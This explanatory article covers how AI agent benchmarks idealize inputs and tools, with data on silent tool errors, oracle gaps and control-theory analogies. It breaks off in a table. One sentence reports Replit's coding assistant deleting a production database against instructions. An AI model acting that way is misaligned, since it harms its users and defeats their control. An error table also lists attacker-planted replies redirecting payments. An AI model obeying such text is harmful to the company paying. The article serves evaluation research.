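# Testing AI agents with clean inputs and reliable tools: what such tests miss

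## How AI agents are tested and what the tests assume

An AI agent is a computer system that pursues a task over several steps. It takes in information, chooses an action, reads the result and chooses again. Most current agents are built around a large language model. The model itself only produces text, so a surrounding program, called the harness, runs the actions the model requests, such as a database query or a payment, and passes the results back. Companies use agents to serve customers, write software and handle paperwork. Researchers measure and compare agents with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule.

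An AI agent gets almost all its information about a task through other software, which is sometimes wrong. For example, text recognition may misread a digit, or a search may return last year's price list. Most benchmark designers leave out such errors, so the agent has accurate information and working tools. The resulting score measures how well the agent makes decisions when what it reads is correct. It is a much less clear indication of how the agent would perform in an ordinary office, where some of what it reads is false.

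### The agent loop

An agent that pays a company's bills might handle a paper invoice as follows. A scanner turns the invoice into an image, and text-recognition software turns the image into characters. The agent reads the supplier's name, an amount and a bank account number. It decides to check the supplier and calls a lookup tool, which returns the supplier's record with the account on file. The agent compares the two account numbers, decides that the invoice is genuine, calls a payment tool, reads the confirmation and reports the bill as paid.

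The agent controls only its decisions and the calls it makes. Everything it reads comes from elsewhere, mostly from upstream components, which are the components that produce the agent's input.

| Point in the loop | What the agent reads | Source in real use | What a clean test supplies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | The request to pay the invoice | An employee | A request with one correct outcome |
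| First observation | Supplier, amount, account number | Scanner and text recognition | The true text of the invoice |
| After the lookup | The supplier's record | Supplier database and its search function | The correct record, every time |
| After the payment | A confirmation | The bank's payment service | A correct confirmation, every time |

In a clean test, or idealized test, the tester replaces the upstream components with correct inputs or with tools that never fail. An end-to-end test runs the agent with the real components it will use. Many tests use some real components and some idealized ones.

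Tian, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Function Calling*, formally state the assumption behind clean tests. They write P(s′ | s, a) for the probability that the environment moves from state s to state s′ after the agent takes action a. In a clean test, this function is P₀, under which a valid tool call reliably returns the documented output. Outages, outdated formats and conflicting sources change the function to Pₕ. If V is the performance of an agent with a fixed way of choosing actions, then V under P₀ minus V under Pₕ is the performance lost to unreliable tools. By their count, neither τ-bench nor ToolBench, two benchmarks described below, includes any of the five kinds of tool hazard they define.

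They add that the agent cannot directly observe which environment it is in, because a stale field looks like a fresh one. The best way to act may therefore differ between the two. An invoice agent that looks up every account number twice wastes effort under P₀. Under Pₕ, the second lookup may stop a wrong payment, but it does not raise the agent's score on a clean test.

### Curated requests and typed words: τ-bench

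*τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) simulates two businesses, an online shop with 115 tasks and an airline with 50. A language model plays a customer with a request, such as returning a water bottle. The agent has a policy document to follow and tools that read and change the company's database. Each tool is a deterministic Python function, so the same call on the same database always gives the same reply. The tools return errors only when the agent makes an invalid call, such as one with a payment method that is not in the customer's profile. At the end, a program compares the database with the single correct final state and checks that the agent told the customer the required facts. The agent scores 1 if both are right and 0 otherwise.

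Under this scoring rule, the designers have to write requests with only one correct outcome. If the customer's instructions don't specify the payment method, two sensible conversations can leave the database in different states, and one of them will count as a failure. So Yao and colleagues wrote an instruction, ran an agent on it, read the transcript and rewrote the instruction until they were certain it was unambiguous. They also ran every shop task more than 40 times and inspected those with little or no success. Some mistakes remained. When Sierra, the company behind the benchmark, released *τ³-Bench* in March 2026, it corrected wrong expected actions and ambiguities in the older tasks. Outside auditors had found many of these problems.

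τ-bench also introduced a measure of consistency, pass^k, the chance that an agent succeeds in all of k independent attempts at a task. If an agent succeeds in c of n trials, the estimate is C(c,k)/C(n,k), averaged over tasks, where C(n,k) is the number of ways to choose k trials from n. In 2024 the model GPT-4o solved about 61% of the shop tasks on a single attempt, but its pass^8 was only about 25%. Those scores are history; the design of the measure still matters. Since the tools reply identically in every run, all the variation comes from the two language models in the conversation. An agent could reach a perfect pass^8 without ever having met a faulty reply.

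Later versions each relax one of the original simplifications. *τ²-Bench* (Barres, Dong and colleagues, 2025) added a telecom company whose customers have their own tools on a simulated phone and must change settings when the agent asks. The 2026 release added document search and speech. The independent tester Artificial Analysis currently runs that release's banking tasks on new models.

In the original test, the customer types, so details such as an order number reach the agent exactly as the customer meant them. The speech version removes this idealization. *τ-Voice* (Ray, Dhandhania and colleagues, 2026) moved 278 of the tasks to a simulated telephone line. The text model GPT-5 completed 85% of them from typed words. Three voice systems completed 31–51% with clear audio, and 26–38% with background noise, varied accents and interruptions. One misheard letter in a name or email address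 often made the whole task fail, because the agent could not identify the customer.

Trouble understanding speech explains only part of the fall from 85%. GPT-5 can reason at length before it answers, while the voice systems have to answer in real time, and a text model without extended reasoning scores only about 54%. Comparing clear with realistic audio is fairer because the model stays the same. xAI's system fell from 51% on clear audio to 38% on realistic audio. Voice systems have also improved quickly, and Sierra put the best score at 67% by April 2026.

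### Simulated services: StableToolBench

The earlier benchmark ToolBench sent the agent's calls to thousands of live web services. When Guo, Cheng and colleagues (2024) tried those services again for *StableToolBench*, only 44.4% of the calls succeeded. About half of the calls they classed as "not available" failed because of errors in how ToolBench had processed the services' documentation. Apart from these, about 23% of all calls failed for reasons such as a lost connection, a missing service or changed parameters, and another 6% failed for lack of authorisation. Published scores could no longer be reproduced. One agent, built on the model ToolLLaMA, had a reported pass rate of 57% on one group of tasks, but Guo and colleagues could get only 34%.

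Guo and colleagues' remedy was a virtual server that first looks for a stored reply to the same call, then tries the real service. If both fail, GPT-4 Turbo writes a reply from the documentation and up to five real examples. They instructed GPT-4 Turbo that the error field "should remain empty". They also argue that a simulated weather service only has to return a reasonable temperature, not today's actual one. They kept only the 765 of 1,100 tasks that a panel of language models judged solvable.

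StableToolBench produces stable scores. With half of the working services switched off, the success rate of an agent using GPT-4 Turbo went from 73.2% to 74.2%, a change within the noise. That is a good result for a benchmark, but it also means that an agent's score contains almost no information about what the agent does when half of its tools go down. Researchers still use StableToolBench, recently in *ParaTool* (2026).

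A successor, *StableToolBench-MirrorAPI* (Guo, Cheng and colleagues, 2025), comes closer to real services by using a model trained to imitate more than 7,000 of them. The training data include about 10,000 error replies, all to faulty requests; the team filtered out failures caused by temporary outages. They then compared the imitation with the real services on 158 queries, after discarding every query that involved an unavailable service. They acknowledge that agents must be able to handle connection failures and that their project does not address this.

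An agent that can back out of a dead end and try another call usually beats one that goes straight through. With the imitated services, the advantage was smaller than the researchers expected, and for GPT-4o it disappeared (30.9% with backtracking, 32.0% without). They think this is probably because fewer services failed, which left less for a second attempt to repair. If so, the simulation had removed some of the failures that make backtracking useful and that a test needs in order to measure it.

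### Why designers idealize

The most common reason for simulating services is that live ones are unstable. *LiveMCPBench* (2025) gives this explanation for why most tool-use benchmarks rely on simulated services, and *T1-Bench* (2026) bases its claim to reproducible evaluation on deterministic data and tools. Deterministic tools also make comparisons fairer. If two laboratories test their agents a month apart on a live search engine, the agents see different pages, and any difference in scores may come from the pages rather than the agents.

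Using stored replies instead of live tools also saves money and reduces risk. A stored reply costs nothing and arrives at once, whereas an invoice agent tested on a company's real bank account could make a mistaken transfer that may be impossible to reverse. ThinkingBox, a Microsoft benchmark, follows the same pattern. It runs the agent in isolated tool sessions and grades it on the records it leaves behind. Kundu (2026) presented the benchmark in October in *The Agent Said It Was Done. The Database Disagreed*.

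Clean inputs also help testers diagnose failures. If the invoice agent pays the wrong sum in an end-to-end test, the tester does not know whether the text recognition or the agent was to blame. Giving the agent the correct text settles the question. Barres and colleagues used this method on their telecom tasks. They compared the normal setting, in which the agent has to talk the customer through each step, with one in which the agent operates the customer's phone itself. Success was about 20 points lower in the normal setting, so much of the difficulty lay in guiding a person rather than in working out the repair.

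Software engineers isolate parts in a similar way. A unit test checks one function against a known answer, often with stand-ins for the components around it. Barres and colleagues tested their simulated tools this way, using a mock database. A unit test covers only one small piece, so engineers don't treat its result as a measure of the finished product's reliability. But readers do treat the score from a clean agent test, which covers a whole task, as a forecast of how the agent will perform.

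A benchmark can include many ambiguous requests and still use tools that make no errors. *AgentNoiseBench* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) separates noise from the user, such as vague or contradictory instructions, from noise in the tools. An agent facing a vague request can ask the user, who usually knows the answer. But if text recognition misreads 1,480 as 7,480 on an invoice, the request to pay it is still clear, and nothing in the conversation prompts the agent to ask.

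### The oracle gap

Testers can measure what an idealization hides by running the same tasks twice. An oracle input is the true value, which the tester supplies in place of the upstream component's output. The oracle gap is the score with oracle inputs minus the score with the real component's inputs:

oracle gap = S(oracle) − S(real)

For the invoice agent, S(oracle) would be the share of invoices it handles correctly when given the true text, and S(real) would be the share it handles correctly when given the scans.

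*τ-Knowledge* (Shi, Zytek and colleagues, 2026) reports figures of this kind for document search. The agent works for a simulated bank with 698 internal documents and has to find the relevant rules before it acts. It either receives exactly the documents the task requires (the oracle condition) or searches for them itself by one of four methods (the real condition). All five models below ran with extended reasoning, and the scores are percentages of tasks solved on a single attempt.

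| Model | Documents supplied | Own search (range over four methods) | Oracle gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 39.7 | 17.8–24.7 | 14.9–21.9 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 36.3 | 18.6–20.6 | 15.7–17.8 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 33.8 | 16.8–22.4 | 11.3–17.0 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 33.3 | 12.9–15.7 | 17.5–20.4 |
| GPT-5.2 | 32.7 | 23.5–25.5 | 7.2–9.3 |

These models date from late 2025 and scores have since risen, but the gaps are still instructive. Gemini 3 Pro's success rate in the oracle condition falls by more than half when it has to search. Search is only part of the problem, since the models failed most of the tasks even when given the right documents (first column).

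The gap here depends on both the search engine and the agent, because the agent writes its own queries. The same engine found 57% of the required documents for Claude Opus 4.5 but only 28% for GPT-5.2 with extended reasoning switched off. With a scanner, however, the agent's skill does not affect the text recognition output unless the agent can order a second scan.

The ranking of the models also changes. GPT-5.2 comes last of the five when the documents are supplied and first under all four search methods. With 97 tasks, one point equals about one task, so the small differences in the table mean little. But GPT-5.2 scores seven points below Claude Opus 4.5 when the documents are supplied, and above it under every search method, by at least five points under three of them and by less than one under the fourth. A bank that chose its agent from the first column would probably have chosen the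 wrong one.

Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) found in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* that, across 15 models, accuracy had risen much faster than reliability, by which they mean consistent behaviour, tolerance of disturbances and well-founded confidence. They cite real failures, including one in which Replit's coding assistant deleted a production database against instructions. That case shows that capable agents can be unreliable, but not that clean testing is the reason, because the failure did not depend on a false input. The maintainers of Princeton University's *TAU-bench Airline Leaderboard* have stopped adding new models so that they can work on measuring reliability.

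An agent's score on clean inputs may not predict how well it will do on messy ones, or how it will rank against other agents. An agent that pays 95 of 100 invoices correctly from error-free text might pay 94 correctly from scans, or 70. The agent that does best on the error-free text might not do best on the scans.

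## Errors that reach an agent from its tools and sensors

An upstream error is a wrong, missing or stale input that arises before the agent decides. Text recognition that reads 1,480 as 7,480 produces one, and so does a thermometer stuck at 19 degrees. *Tool-Calling LLM Agents Under Realistic MCP Faults* (2026) uses two terms from dependability engineering. A fault is the underlying cause, such as a bug or an outage, and a service failure is the resulting difference between the reply and what the caller expects. An agent that gets an empty list of invoices can't tell from the list whether the supplier has sent none, the database has lost some records or the service misread the query, though each case needs a different next step.

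### Five distinctions

An explicit error comes with a sign of failure, such as a timeout or an error code. Web services attach a numeric status to each reply, where 200 means success and numbers in the 400s and 500s mean errors. A silent error is a well-formed, plausible reply that is wrong but carries no sign of failure. Yang, Li and colleagues (2026) studied how commands change on their way from an agent to the program that runs them in *Do Tool Calls Execute as Intended?* They call a change silent if the reply contains neither an error flag nor an error message about the command's syntax. Plausibility also matters, because an agent may notice a price of −$50 but has no reason to notice one that is $10 too high.

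A transient error clears when the agent repeats the call, and a persistent one does not. An error is recoverable if some available action still leads to the right result, so recoverability depends on the agent's tools as much as on the fault. *MCP Error Messages Written for Developers Hurt the Most Capable Agents Most* (Xu and Wu, 2026) examined 150 widely used servers that offer tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting agents to tools. Of the servers' 3,001 error messages, 949 include a next step, and half of those steps depend on information about the caller that the server cannot access. For problems with login credentials, 62 of the 67 steps require a terminal command, a configuration change or a web page. An agent that has only the server's own tools cannot follow such advice, though one with a terminal may be able to. When Xu and Wu replaced the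 terminal command with the name of a login tool on the server, recovery from expired credentials rose to 84%.

Random errors vary from call to call without a pattern, while systematic errors recur whenever the same condition holds. Yang and colleagues describe a systematic error in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. On Windows, a component between the agent and the command line cuts off any quoted argument at 8,186 characters, so the error affects only very long commands. Repeating a reading helps only against random errors. If a thermometer reads two degrees high, the average of a thousand readings will still be two degrees high.

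Most errors are accidental, but an attacker can plant one designed to pass the agent's checks. For *Invariant-Aware Harness Enforcement to Protect LLM Agents from Silent API Failures*, Dip, Ouyang and Motlhabi (2026) built a test service with a "consistent lie" setting, in which all the false counts agree with one another. An agent that cross-checks the counts will find nothing wrong.

Five two-way distinctions give 32 combinations, but many call for the same response. The table gives example replies to the invoice agent for combinations that call for different responses. The error codes come from lists compiled for a benchmark in *When Tools Fail* (Zhu, Ma and colleagues, 2026).

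| Combination | Reply the agent reads | What would put it right |
|---|---|---|
| Explicit, transient, recoverable | "503 Service Temporarily Unavailable" | The same call a moment later |
| Explicit, persistent, recoverable | "410 API Version Deprecated", while a second lookup tool works | The second tool |
| Explicit, persistent, not recoverable | "403 Account Suspended", with no other way to pay | Nothing; the agent should stop and report |
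| Silent, transient, random | Another supplier's record, on one call only | A repeat call and a comparison |
| Silent, persistent, systematic, recoverable | "4,812 unpaid invoices", because the service ignored a misnamed supplier filter | The correct filter name |
| Silent, persistent, not recoverable | "Amount: 7,480" for a bill of 1,480, with no other copy in reach | Nothing the agent can do alone |
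| Silent, planted | A supplier record with an account number that an attacker inserted | A source the attacker doesn't control |
| Explicit, planted | "Payment failed. Resend to the new account below", written by an attacker | The account number on file |

### Cases that blur the distinctions

Suppose a price service refreshes its stored copy of a supplier's price list every night. If the supplier raises a price at 11 a.m., an agent that asks at noon gets the old price, even if it calls again. The error is gone by the next morning, so whether it is transient or persistent depends on how long the agent can wait. In the benchmark by Zhu and colleagues, a transient fault affects only the first call to a tool, so an immediate retry always clears it, which would not happen with the stale price.

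A truncated page of results falls between an explicit error and a silent one. Suppose an agent asks for 500 invoices from a service that allows 100 per page, and the service returns 100 correct records with status 200. If the reply also gives the total number of matches as 340, the agent can detect the truncation by comparing the two numbers. Without the total, a truncated page looks like a complete one. The documentation may state the limit, in which case the service works as described and the mistake is in the request.

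When a tool returns a "success" message for an update that the database never stored, whether the error is recoverable depends on when the agent checks. The invoice agent can read the record back and find the old value, but it must do so before something else relies on the new one. Repeating an address change does no harm, but repeating a payment costs the company money if the first one went through. When Dip and colleagues tried a harness that sent every call twice, it repeated a booking, payment or message 2.36 times per run. The failed update happens after the agent's decision, but it still counts as an upstream error for the next decision because the agent reads the false confirmation before making it.

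When two sources disagree, an agent can detect the conflict, but the values alone don't show which is wrong or whether the error is accidental or planted. If the account number on an invoice differs from the one on file, text recognition may have misread a digit, the supplier may have changed banks, or someone may have forged the invoice. Tian and colleagues include such conflicts in their benchmark and do not decide the correct answer by a vote among the sources. That is sensible, since two sources that copy the same faulty database would outvote a third that is right.

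*SilentProbe* (Li, Guo and colleagues, 2026) reports a case on the border between an upstream error and an agent's own mistake. The documentation of a car-listing service describes a vehicle's condition as "used or new", although the service also accepts a code for certified pre-owned cars. Language models asked to find certified pre-owned cars sent "used" in all 23 attempts, and the service returned 21 plausible listings that did not match the request. The service correctly answered the query it received, and the error came from the incomplete documentation, which the agent also reads.

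### Three published classifications

Three benchmarks from 2026 each classify tool errors in a different way.

Zhu and colleagues' benchmark, ToolMaze, classifies errors as explicit or implicit (their word for silent) and as transient or permanent. Its explicit errors are ready-made replies, nine transient and twelve permanent. For implicit errors, a language model writes a corrupted reply of one of nine types, such as a temperature that no city could have or a stated total of 10 above a list of two items. The model's instructions require errors that an agent can detect by common sense or basic logic, without any outside check. This gives every agent a fair chance, but it excludes errors like the misread invoice, because 7,480 is as reasonable an amount as 1,480. Tasks also differ in recoverability. Some offer no alternative to the broken tool, so if the fault is permanent, the agent succeeds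 by stopping and reporting the problem.

Tian and colleagues sort the five hazards in their benchmark, ToolBench-X, by where the mismatch occurs:

- **Specification drift:** the tool no longer matches its documentation, for example because a field has a new name or a value has a different unit.
- **Invocation error:** something between the agent and the tool drops, renames or cuts part of a valid call.
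- **Execution failure:** the call arrives, but the tool times out or crashes.
- **Output drift:** the right value arrives in an unexpected form, such as inside an extra layer of formatting.
- **Cross-source conflict:** the answer depends on several sources that are incomplete or inconsistent.

Classifying faults by location helps with repair, since a renamed field and a crashed server need different responses. The classification also covers damage to the agent's outgoing calls, which is easy to overlook. But Tian and colleagues keep at least one route to the correct answer open in every task, so the benchmark never tests whether an agent gives up when it should. It also leaves out false "success" messages, because their instructions for generating the faults forbid presenting a hard failure as a success.

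To build AgentNoiseBench, Wang and colleagues examined large-scale logs of people working with agents and selected kinds of noise that were both common and harmful. On the tool side, these are execution failures, incomplete responses, erroneous outputs, misleading signals and redundant information. Li and colleagues point out that Wang's team reports no real-world rate for them. Wang's team also set the severity of the noise without using the logs, by tuning the instructions of their noise generator to disrupt a reference agent as much as possible while keeping the task solvable. The kinds of error are realistic, but their strength is closer to that of a deliberate attack.

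Li and colleagues also object that the five types omit what they call a silent drop, where a service discards a filter and returns everything. Redundant information, one of the five, is similar because the reply contains records the agent did not ask for. But each of those records is true, and if the service returns only a count, the agent has no extra records to notice.

| Distinction | ToolMaze | ToolBench-X | AgentNoiseBench |
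|---|---|---|---|
| Explicit or silent | Tests each separately | Mixes both within its hazards | Has one explicit type; the rest are mostly silent |
| Transient or persistent | Tests each separately | Does not vary it separately | Does not vary it separately |
| Recoverable or not | Includes both, depending on the task | Recoverable only | Recoverable only |
| Random or systematic | Does not distinguish them | Has some systematic faults, such as renamed fields | Does not distinguish them |
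| Accidental or planted | Accidental | Accidental | Accidental types, tuned to do harm |
| Notable omission | Plausible wrong values | Failures that look like successes | Discarded filters |

None of the three would show how an agent handles a plausible but wrong number that a tool returns on every call and no other tool can correct. A practical reason to leave out such errors is that failing on them is weak evidence of the agent's skill, since no action leads to the right answer and nothing in the reply looks suspicious. But to a company deciding whether to use the agent, a wrong payment matters whether or not the agent could have avoided it.

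### A survey of 15 research services

Dip and colleagues also surveyed 15 public research APIs, the parts of services that accept requests from other programs, for silent errors. These included databases of genes, proteins, scientific papers, clinical trials and wildlife observations. The team sent each API the same query with no filter, then with a correctly named filter, and then with two or three plausible but wrong filter names. On the gene database of NCBI, a US government centre, for example, they wrote `organism=human` where the documentation requires `human[orgn]` inside the search term. If the misnamed filter gave exactly the unfiltered count, with a success status (200) and no warning, the service had ignored it.

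The tests also included a valid filter with a mistyped value, such as a bad date, and a request for more records per page than the service allows.

| Probe | Services tested | Services with a silent fault | What those services did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misnamed filter | 15 | 10 | Returned the count for everything |
| Mistyped value | 14 | 3 | Returned the count for everything |
| Oversized page | 14 | 6 | Returned fewer records, with no error |
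| Any of the three | 15 | 11 | |

The largest error came from ChEMBL, a database of chemical compounds, which returned 2,921,148 records instead of 4,225, or 691 times the correct number. This multiple is the number of all records divided by the number that match the filter, so a narrower filter would have produced a larger multiple from the same fault. Five of the ten services that ignored a misnamed filter inflated the count by a factor of only two to four. These smaller errors may be more dangerous, because an agent might question a count of nearly three million but would have little reason to question 18,185 wildlife observations when the true number was 11,212.

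The count of three services that failed with mistyped values depends on how failure is defined. Five other services applied the bad value as written, which usually gave no results. Dip and colleagues treat that as correct behaviour, but Li and colleagues, in a similar test, classify an empty reply as a silent failure if a correct value would have found records. Under their definition the count would be higher, perhaps as high as eight. The overall total would stay at 11, because all five services had already failed the test with misnamed filters.

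The survey covers a small sample of public research services that need no credentials. Dip and colleagues sent only requests that read data, so the survey provides no evidence about payments, bookings or updates. A service counted as faulty if it mishandled even one plausible mistake. Semantic Scholar, one of the four services with no recorded fault, limited the number of requests, so it completed only the test with misnamed filters. The team's benchmark includes other faults, such as combining two conditions with "or" instead of "and", but the team did not measure how often these occur in real services.

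The survey also doesn't measure how often agents make faulty requests, only what happens after they do. Given accurate documentation for nine of the services, agents built on seven open models answered 92% of counting questions correctly. So although 11 of 15 services can fail silently, silent failures could still be rare in everyday use, as long as the documentation is right.

### What is known about failure rates in production

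Li and colleagues tested commercial services and found that whether a service reported a faulty value depended on how the rules for a request were published. Some services list the accepted values in a schema, which software can check automatically, while others explain them only in prose. The services reported an error in all 111 cases with a checkable rule, but failed silently in 44 of the 61 cases where the rule existed only in prose. On one service for finding business contacts, the job level `vp` returned 28,417 people and `vice_president` returned none. When the team wrote a range of company sizes with a hyphen instead of a comma, the service returned 160,884 people, exactly as many as with no size filter.

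These tests covered 27 vendors, all reached through one intermediary, Monid. Li and colleagues are affiliated with Monid, and its checks produced 110 of the 111 honest errors before the request reached a vendor. The result is therefore good evidence that checkable rules prevent silent errors, but weak evidence about how carefully vendors handle bad requests. In a separate review of 2,501 public API descriptions, only 15.2% of 721,320 parameters had any rule that software could check. Many of the remaining parameters, such as free-text search terms, may not need one.

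Yang and colleagues come closest to measuring how often such errors occur in ordinary work. They examined 47,828 commands that coding agents ran for six developers at a company over 11 weeks. Among commands containing code, escape sequences or long text, Claude Code's command tool altered 12.0% before they reached the program. The share of all its commands was lower, because simpler ones arrived intact. When the alteration affected backslashes, the wrong action ran without any reported error in 80.7% of cases. These figures come from one company's Windows machines and cover only damage to outgoing commands, not wrong answers returned by commands that arrived intact.

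Other sources report narrower measures than a failure rate. *The Open Source Economic Index of AI Adoption and Capability* (2026) describes an attempt to connect to 1,520 MCP servers listed in a public directory. Only 627 accepted a connection without a purchase or a special key, and 416 of those had at least one tool that returned real data. This suggests that many listed tools do not work at all, but it does not show how accurate the working ones are. *Real Faults in Model Context Protocol (MCP) Software* (2026) classifies problems that people reported, including 63 with calling or running tools, but calculating a failure rate would also require the number of successful calls.

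So there is no general figure for how often a production tool gives an agent a silently wrong answer. Silent errors are hard to count because an ordinary log records the agent's call and the reply, and both look normal. Li and colleagues also argue that a single overall rate would mostly reflect which services a researcher sampled. A company can still measure the services its own agents use by comparing replies with and without a filter, as both teams did. All of Li and colleagues' experiments together cost less than $8.

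## When an agent can be tested apart from its inputs

A company could test its text recognition on a set of scans, test its invoice agent on error-free text, and combine the two results into a forecast for the whole system. The forecast is sound if three premises hold:

1. The best decision rule is the same whether the agent reads true values or estimates of them.
2. The errors in the inputs do not depend on what the agent does.
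3. The loss from bad decisions and the loss from bad inputs add up to the total loss.

All three hold in a simple case. Suppose a controller must choose a heater setting u to match the heat a room needs, x, and the penalty for a mismatch is (u − x)². The controller has only an estimate of x, written x̂, which is right on average and has an average squared error of Σ. The expected penalty is

E[(u − x)²] = (u − x̂)² + Σ

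The best setting is u = x̂, the same rule the controller would follow if it knew x, with the estimate in place of the true value. The decision and the estimate contribute separate terms to the loss, and no choice of u changes Σ. An engineer could therefore test the controller and the thermometer separately and add the losses.

The first premise no longer holds if the penalty is different. If too little heat bursts a pipe and too much only wastes fuel, the best setting is above x̂ by a margin that depends on how uncertain the estimate is. In a test with perfect readings, that margin would look like waste.

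### The separation principle

Control engineers have proved that the premises hold for a large class of systems that change over time. The state x, such as a robot's position and velocity, follows ẋ = Ax + Bu + w, and the sensors report y = Cx + v. The command is u, the matrices A, B and C are known, w is a random disturbance, and v is sensor noise. Both w and v have Gaussian (bell-curve) distributions. The cost J is the sum of the squared deviations of the state and the squared control effort. Engineers call this the linear-quadratic-Gaussian (LQG) problem.

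If the controller could see x, the best rule would be u = −Kx, where the matrix K sets how strongly it reacts. Since it can't, it uses a Kalman filter, which predicts the state from the model and the last command, then corrects the prediction with the new sensor reading. According to the separation principle, the best rule is now u = −Kx̂, with the same K. The textbook *Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics* (2026) proves this by rewriting the expected cost as

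E[J] = constant + ½ E ∫ (u + Kx̂)ᵀ R (u + Kx̂) dt

where R is the price of control effort. The constant includes the cost of estimation errors, and no command can change it. The integral is zero when u = −Kx̂.

Estimation errors do not depend on the commands because each command enters both the real system and the filter's prediction, so it cancels out of the difference between them. In *The Separation Principle in Stochastic Control, Redux*, Georgiou and Lindquist (2011) describe how early writers often assumed this independence without proof, although a nonlinear controller might conceivably extract extra information from the data. This difficulty arises in continuous time, not in the usual step-by-step formulation.

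Even here, an engineer can't tell how much sensor errors will hurt performance without knowing the controller, because the same error does more harm when K is large. The theorem also applies only to the best controller. It does not guarantee that if one imperfect controller beats another when both are given true states, it will still do so when both are given estimates, and all AI agents are imperfect.

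Nonlinear dynamics, constraints, non-quadratic cost functions and sensing that depends on the controller's actions can all break the separation. An invoice agent has most of these features. It chooses among a few distinct actions, the harm from paying the wrong account can't be measured as a small squared deviation, and what the agent observes depends on what it decides to look up.

### Doyle's counterexample

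The separation principle also assumes the model of the system is exact. Engineers therefore want a stability margin, the amount by which the real system can differ from the model and remain stable. Suppose the motor delivers m times the commanded force, where the model assumes m = 1. Under standard conditions, a controller that sees the full state and uses the best K keeps the system stable for every m above ½.

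Doyle (1978), in *Guaranteed margins for LQG regulators*, asked what margins remain once a Kalman filter supplies the state. The whole abstract reads "There are none." His counterexample has two state variables, one sensor and one motor. *no gain margins lqg* (2017) works through the algebra. If f is the strength of the controller's reaction and d the strength of the filter's correction, the combined system can be stable only if

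m < 1 + 1/(df)

When d and f are both 10,000, a motor that is one part in a million too strong makes the system unstable. With the same f, the full-state controller keeps the system stable for every m from 0.0004 upward. Lowering d and f to about 4.2 helps only a little, raising the limit to a motor 5.6% too strong.

The failure can be traced to the premise that input errors do not depend on actions. The filter still predicts as if m were 1, so without noise the estimation error e = x − x̂ follows

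ė = (A − LC)e + (m − 1)Bu

where L is the filter's correction matrix. If m = 1, the last term disappears and the error is independent of the commands. Otherwise each command adds to the error in the estimate, which then shapes the next command.

Many combined controllers have comfortable margins, but the designer has to check each one. An engineer who tested only the full-state controller would measure a wide margin even if the combined controller's margin were narrow.

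### When a check is worth its cost

An agent works under partial observation when its inputs do not fully reveal the state of the world. *Planning and acting in partially observable stochastic domains* (Kaelbling, Littman and Cassandra, 1998) illustrates the problem with a tiger behind one of two doors. The agent gains 10 points for opening the safe door, loses 100 for opening the tiger's door, and loses 1 each time it listens. Listening correctly indicates the tiger's door 85% of the time.

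An agent that knows where the tiger is should open the safe door without listening. An agent that doesn't know loses 45 points on average if it opens a door at random, and 7.5 if it listens once and trusts the result. Its best long-run policy is to keep listening until it has heard the tiger behind one door two more times than behind the other, which earns about 4 points per door opened. If listening is only 65% accurate, the agent should wait for a difference of five.

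So the best rule for an informed agent differs from the best rule for an uninformed one. An uninformed agent has to consider how likely it is to be wrong, as well as which state is most likely. Some planning methods save computation by assuming that all uncertainty will vanish after the next step. *Value-Function Approximations for Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* (2011) notes that, in some problems, a controller that plans this way may never act to gain information.

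A check has value only if its result could change what the agent does. *When Is a Memory Safe Enough to Act On?* (2026) derives the conditions under which this holds for an agent that can act, refuse or check first. Suppose 10% of invoices have a wrong account number, a wrong payment costs $100, and passing an invoice to a person costs $20. Paying without a check then costs $10 per invoice on average. A check that costs $1 and is right 90% of the time would confirm 82% of the invoices, of which about 1.2% are still wrong, and flag the other 18%, of which half are wrong. If the agent pays the confirmed invoices and passes the flagged ones to a person, the average cost falls to $5.60.

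In a clean test no account number is wrong, so the same check costs $1 and saves nothing. The check also saves nothing when some account numbers are wrong but a wrong payment costs only $30. Paying a flagged invoice would then cost $15 on average, which is less than the $20 it costs to get a person's help.

Current models often misjudge when to check. In *Can LLMs Trust Appropriately?* (2026), models could pay to test a collaborator before relying on it, and skipping the test was the best choice in 32 of 74 scenarios. Six models repeatedly paid for unnecessary tests, and Sonnet did so in 29 of those 32 scenarios. The models also skipped some tests worth running. A tester therefore needs tasks with reliable inputs as well as tasks with faulty ones, since a benchmark full of faulty inputs would reward an agent that checks everything.

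When an agent can check its information, its actions also affect the errors in that information. Control theorists call this double role of an action the dual effect. *Dual Effect and Certainty Equivalence Revisited for a Linear-Gaussian Dual Control Problem* (Wang, Ju and Hjalmarsson, 2026) studies a very simple case, in which a controller learns an unknown number θ from readings y = θu + e, where u is the controller's command and e is noise with variance 1. Each reading changes the variance of the uncertainty about θ from P to P/(1 + Pu²). The controller learns nothing if u = 0, while u = 3 reduces a variance of 1 to 0.1.

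The sensor noise may also depend on the state. For example, a camera captures a sign more clearly from close up. *State-Dependent Observation Noise Reintroduces Epistemic Value in Linear-Gaussian Active Inference* (2026) shows that this dependence is enough to make information worth seeking, even in an otherwise linear system.

The loss from ignoring the dual effect can grow with the length of the task. *Performance Gaps Between Open-Loop, Certainty-Equivalent, and Optimal Control Under Action-Dependent Observations* (Maynard-Zhang, Choi and colleagues, 2026) analyses a controller that treats its estimate as the truth. When the estimate is near zero, the controller acts weakly, so its next reading carries little information. If readings are moderately informative, this controller beats a fixed plan that ignores all readings by only a bounded amount, however long the task, while a controller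 that occasionally probes for information gains an advantage proportional to the task's length. If readings are highly informative, the controller that treats its estimate as the truth also gains a proportional advantage. If they are very weak, no controller gains much.

The simple rule of treating the estimate as the truth can be optimal even when there is a dual effect. Theorists once thought they had proved otherwise, but Derpich and Yüksel later found a counterexample.

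### How a ranking can reverse

For an agent π, Tian and colleagues measure the performance lost to unreliable tools as the clean score V₀ minus the score with faulty tools, Vₕ:

loss(π) = V₀(π) − Vₕ(π)

If the only faults are misread inputs, this loss is the oracle gap.

Suppose agent A pays each invoice as soon as it reads it, while agent B first checks the details against another source. When the text has no errors, A handles 95% of invoices correctly and B 94%, because B's check occasionally holds up a genuine bill. Now suppose 10% of the invoices contain a misreading that nothing flags. A acts on all of these and fails. B catches 80% of them and handles those as well as it handles error-free ones.

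A: 0.90 × 95 = 85.5

B: (0.90 + 0.10 × 0.80) × 94 = 92.1

| Agent | Clean score (%) | Score with 10% misreads (%) | Loss (points) |
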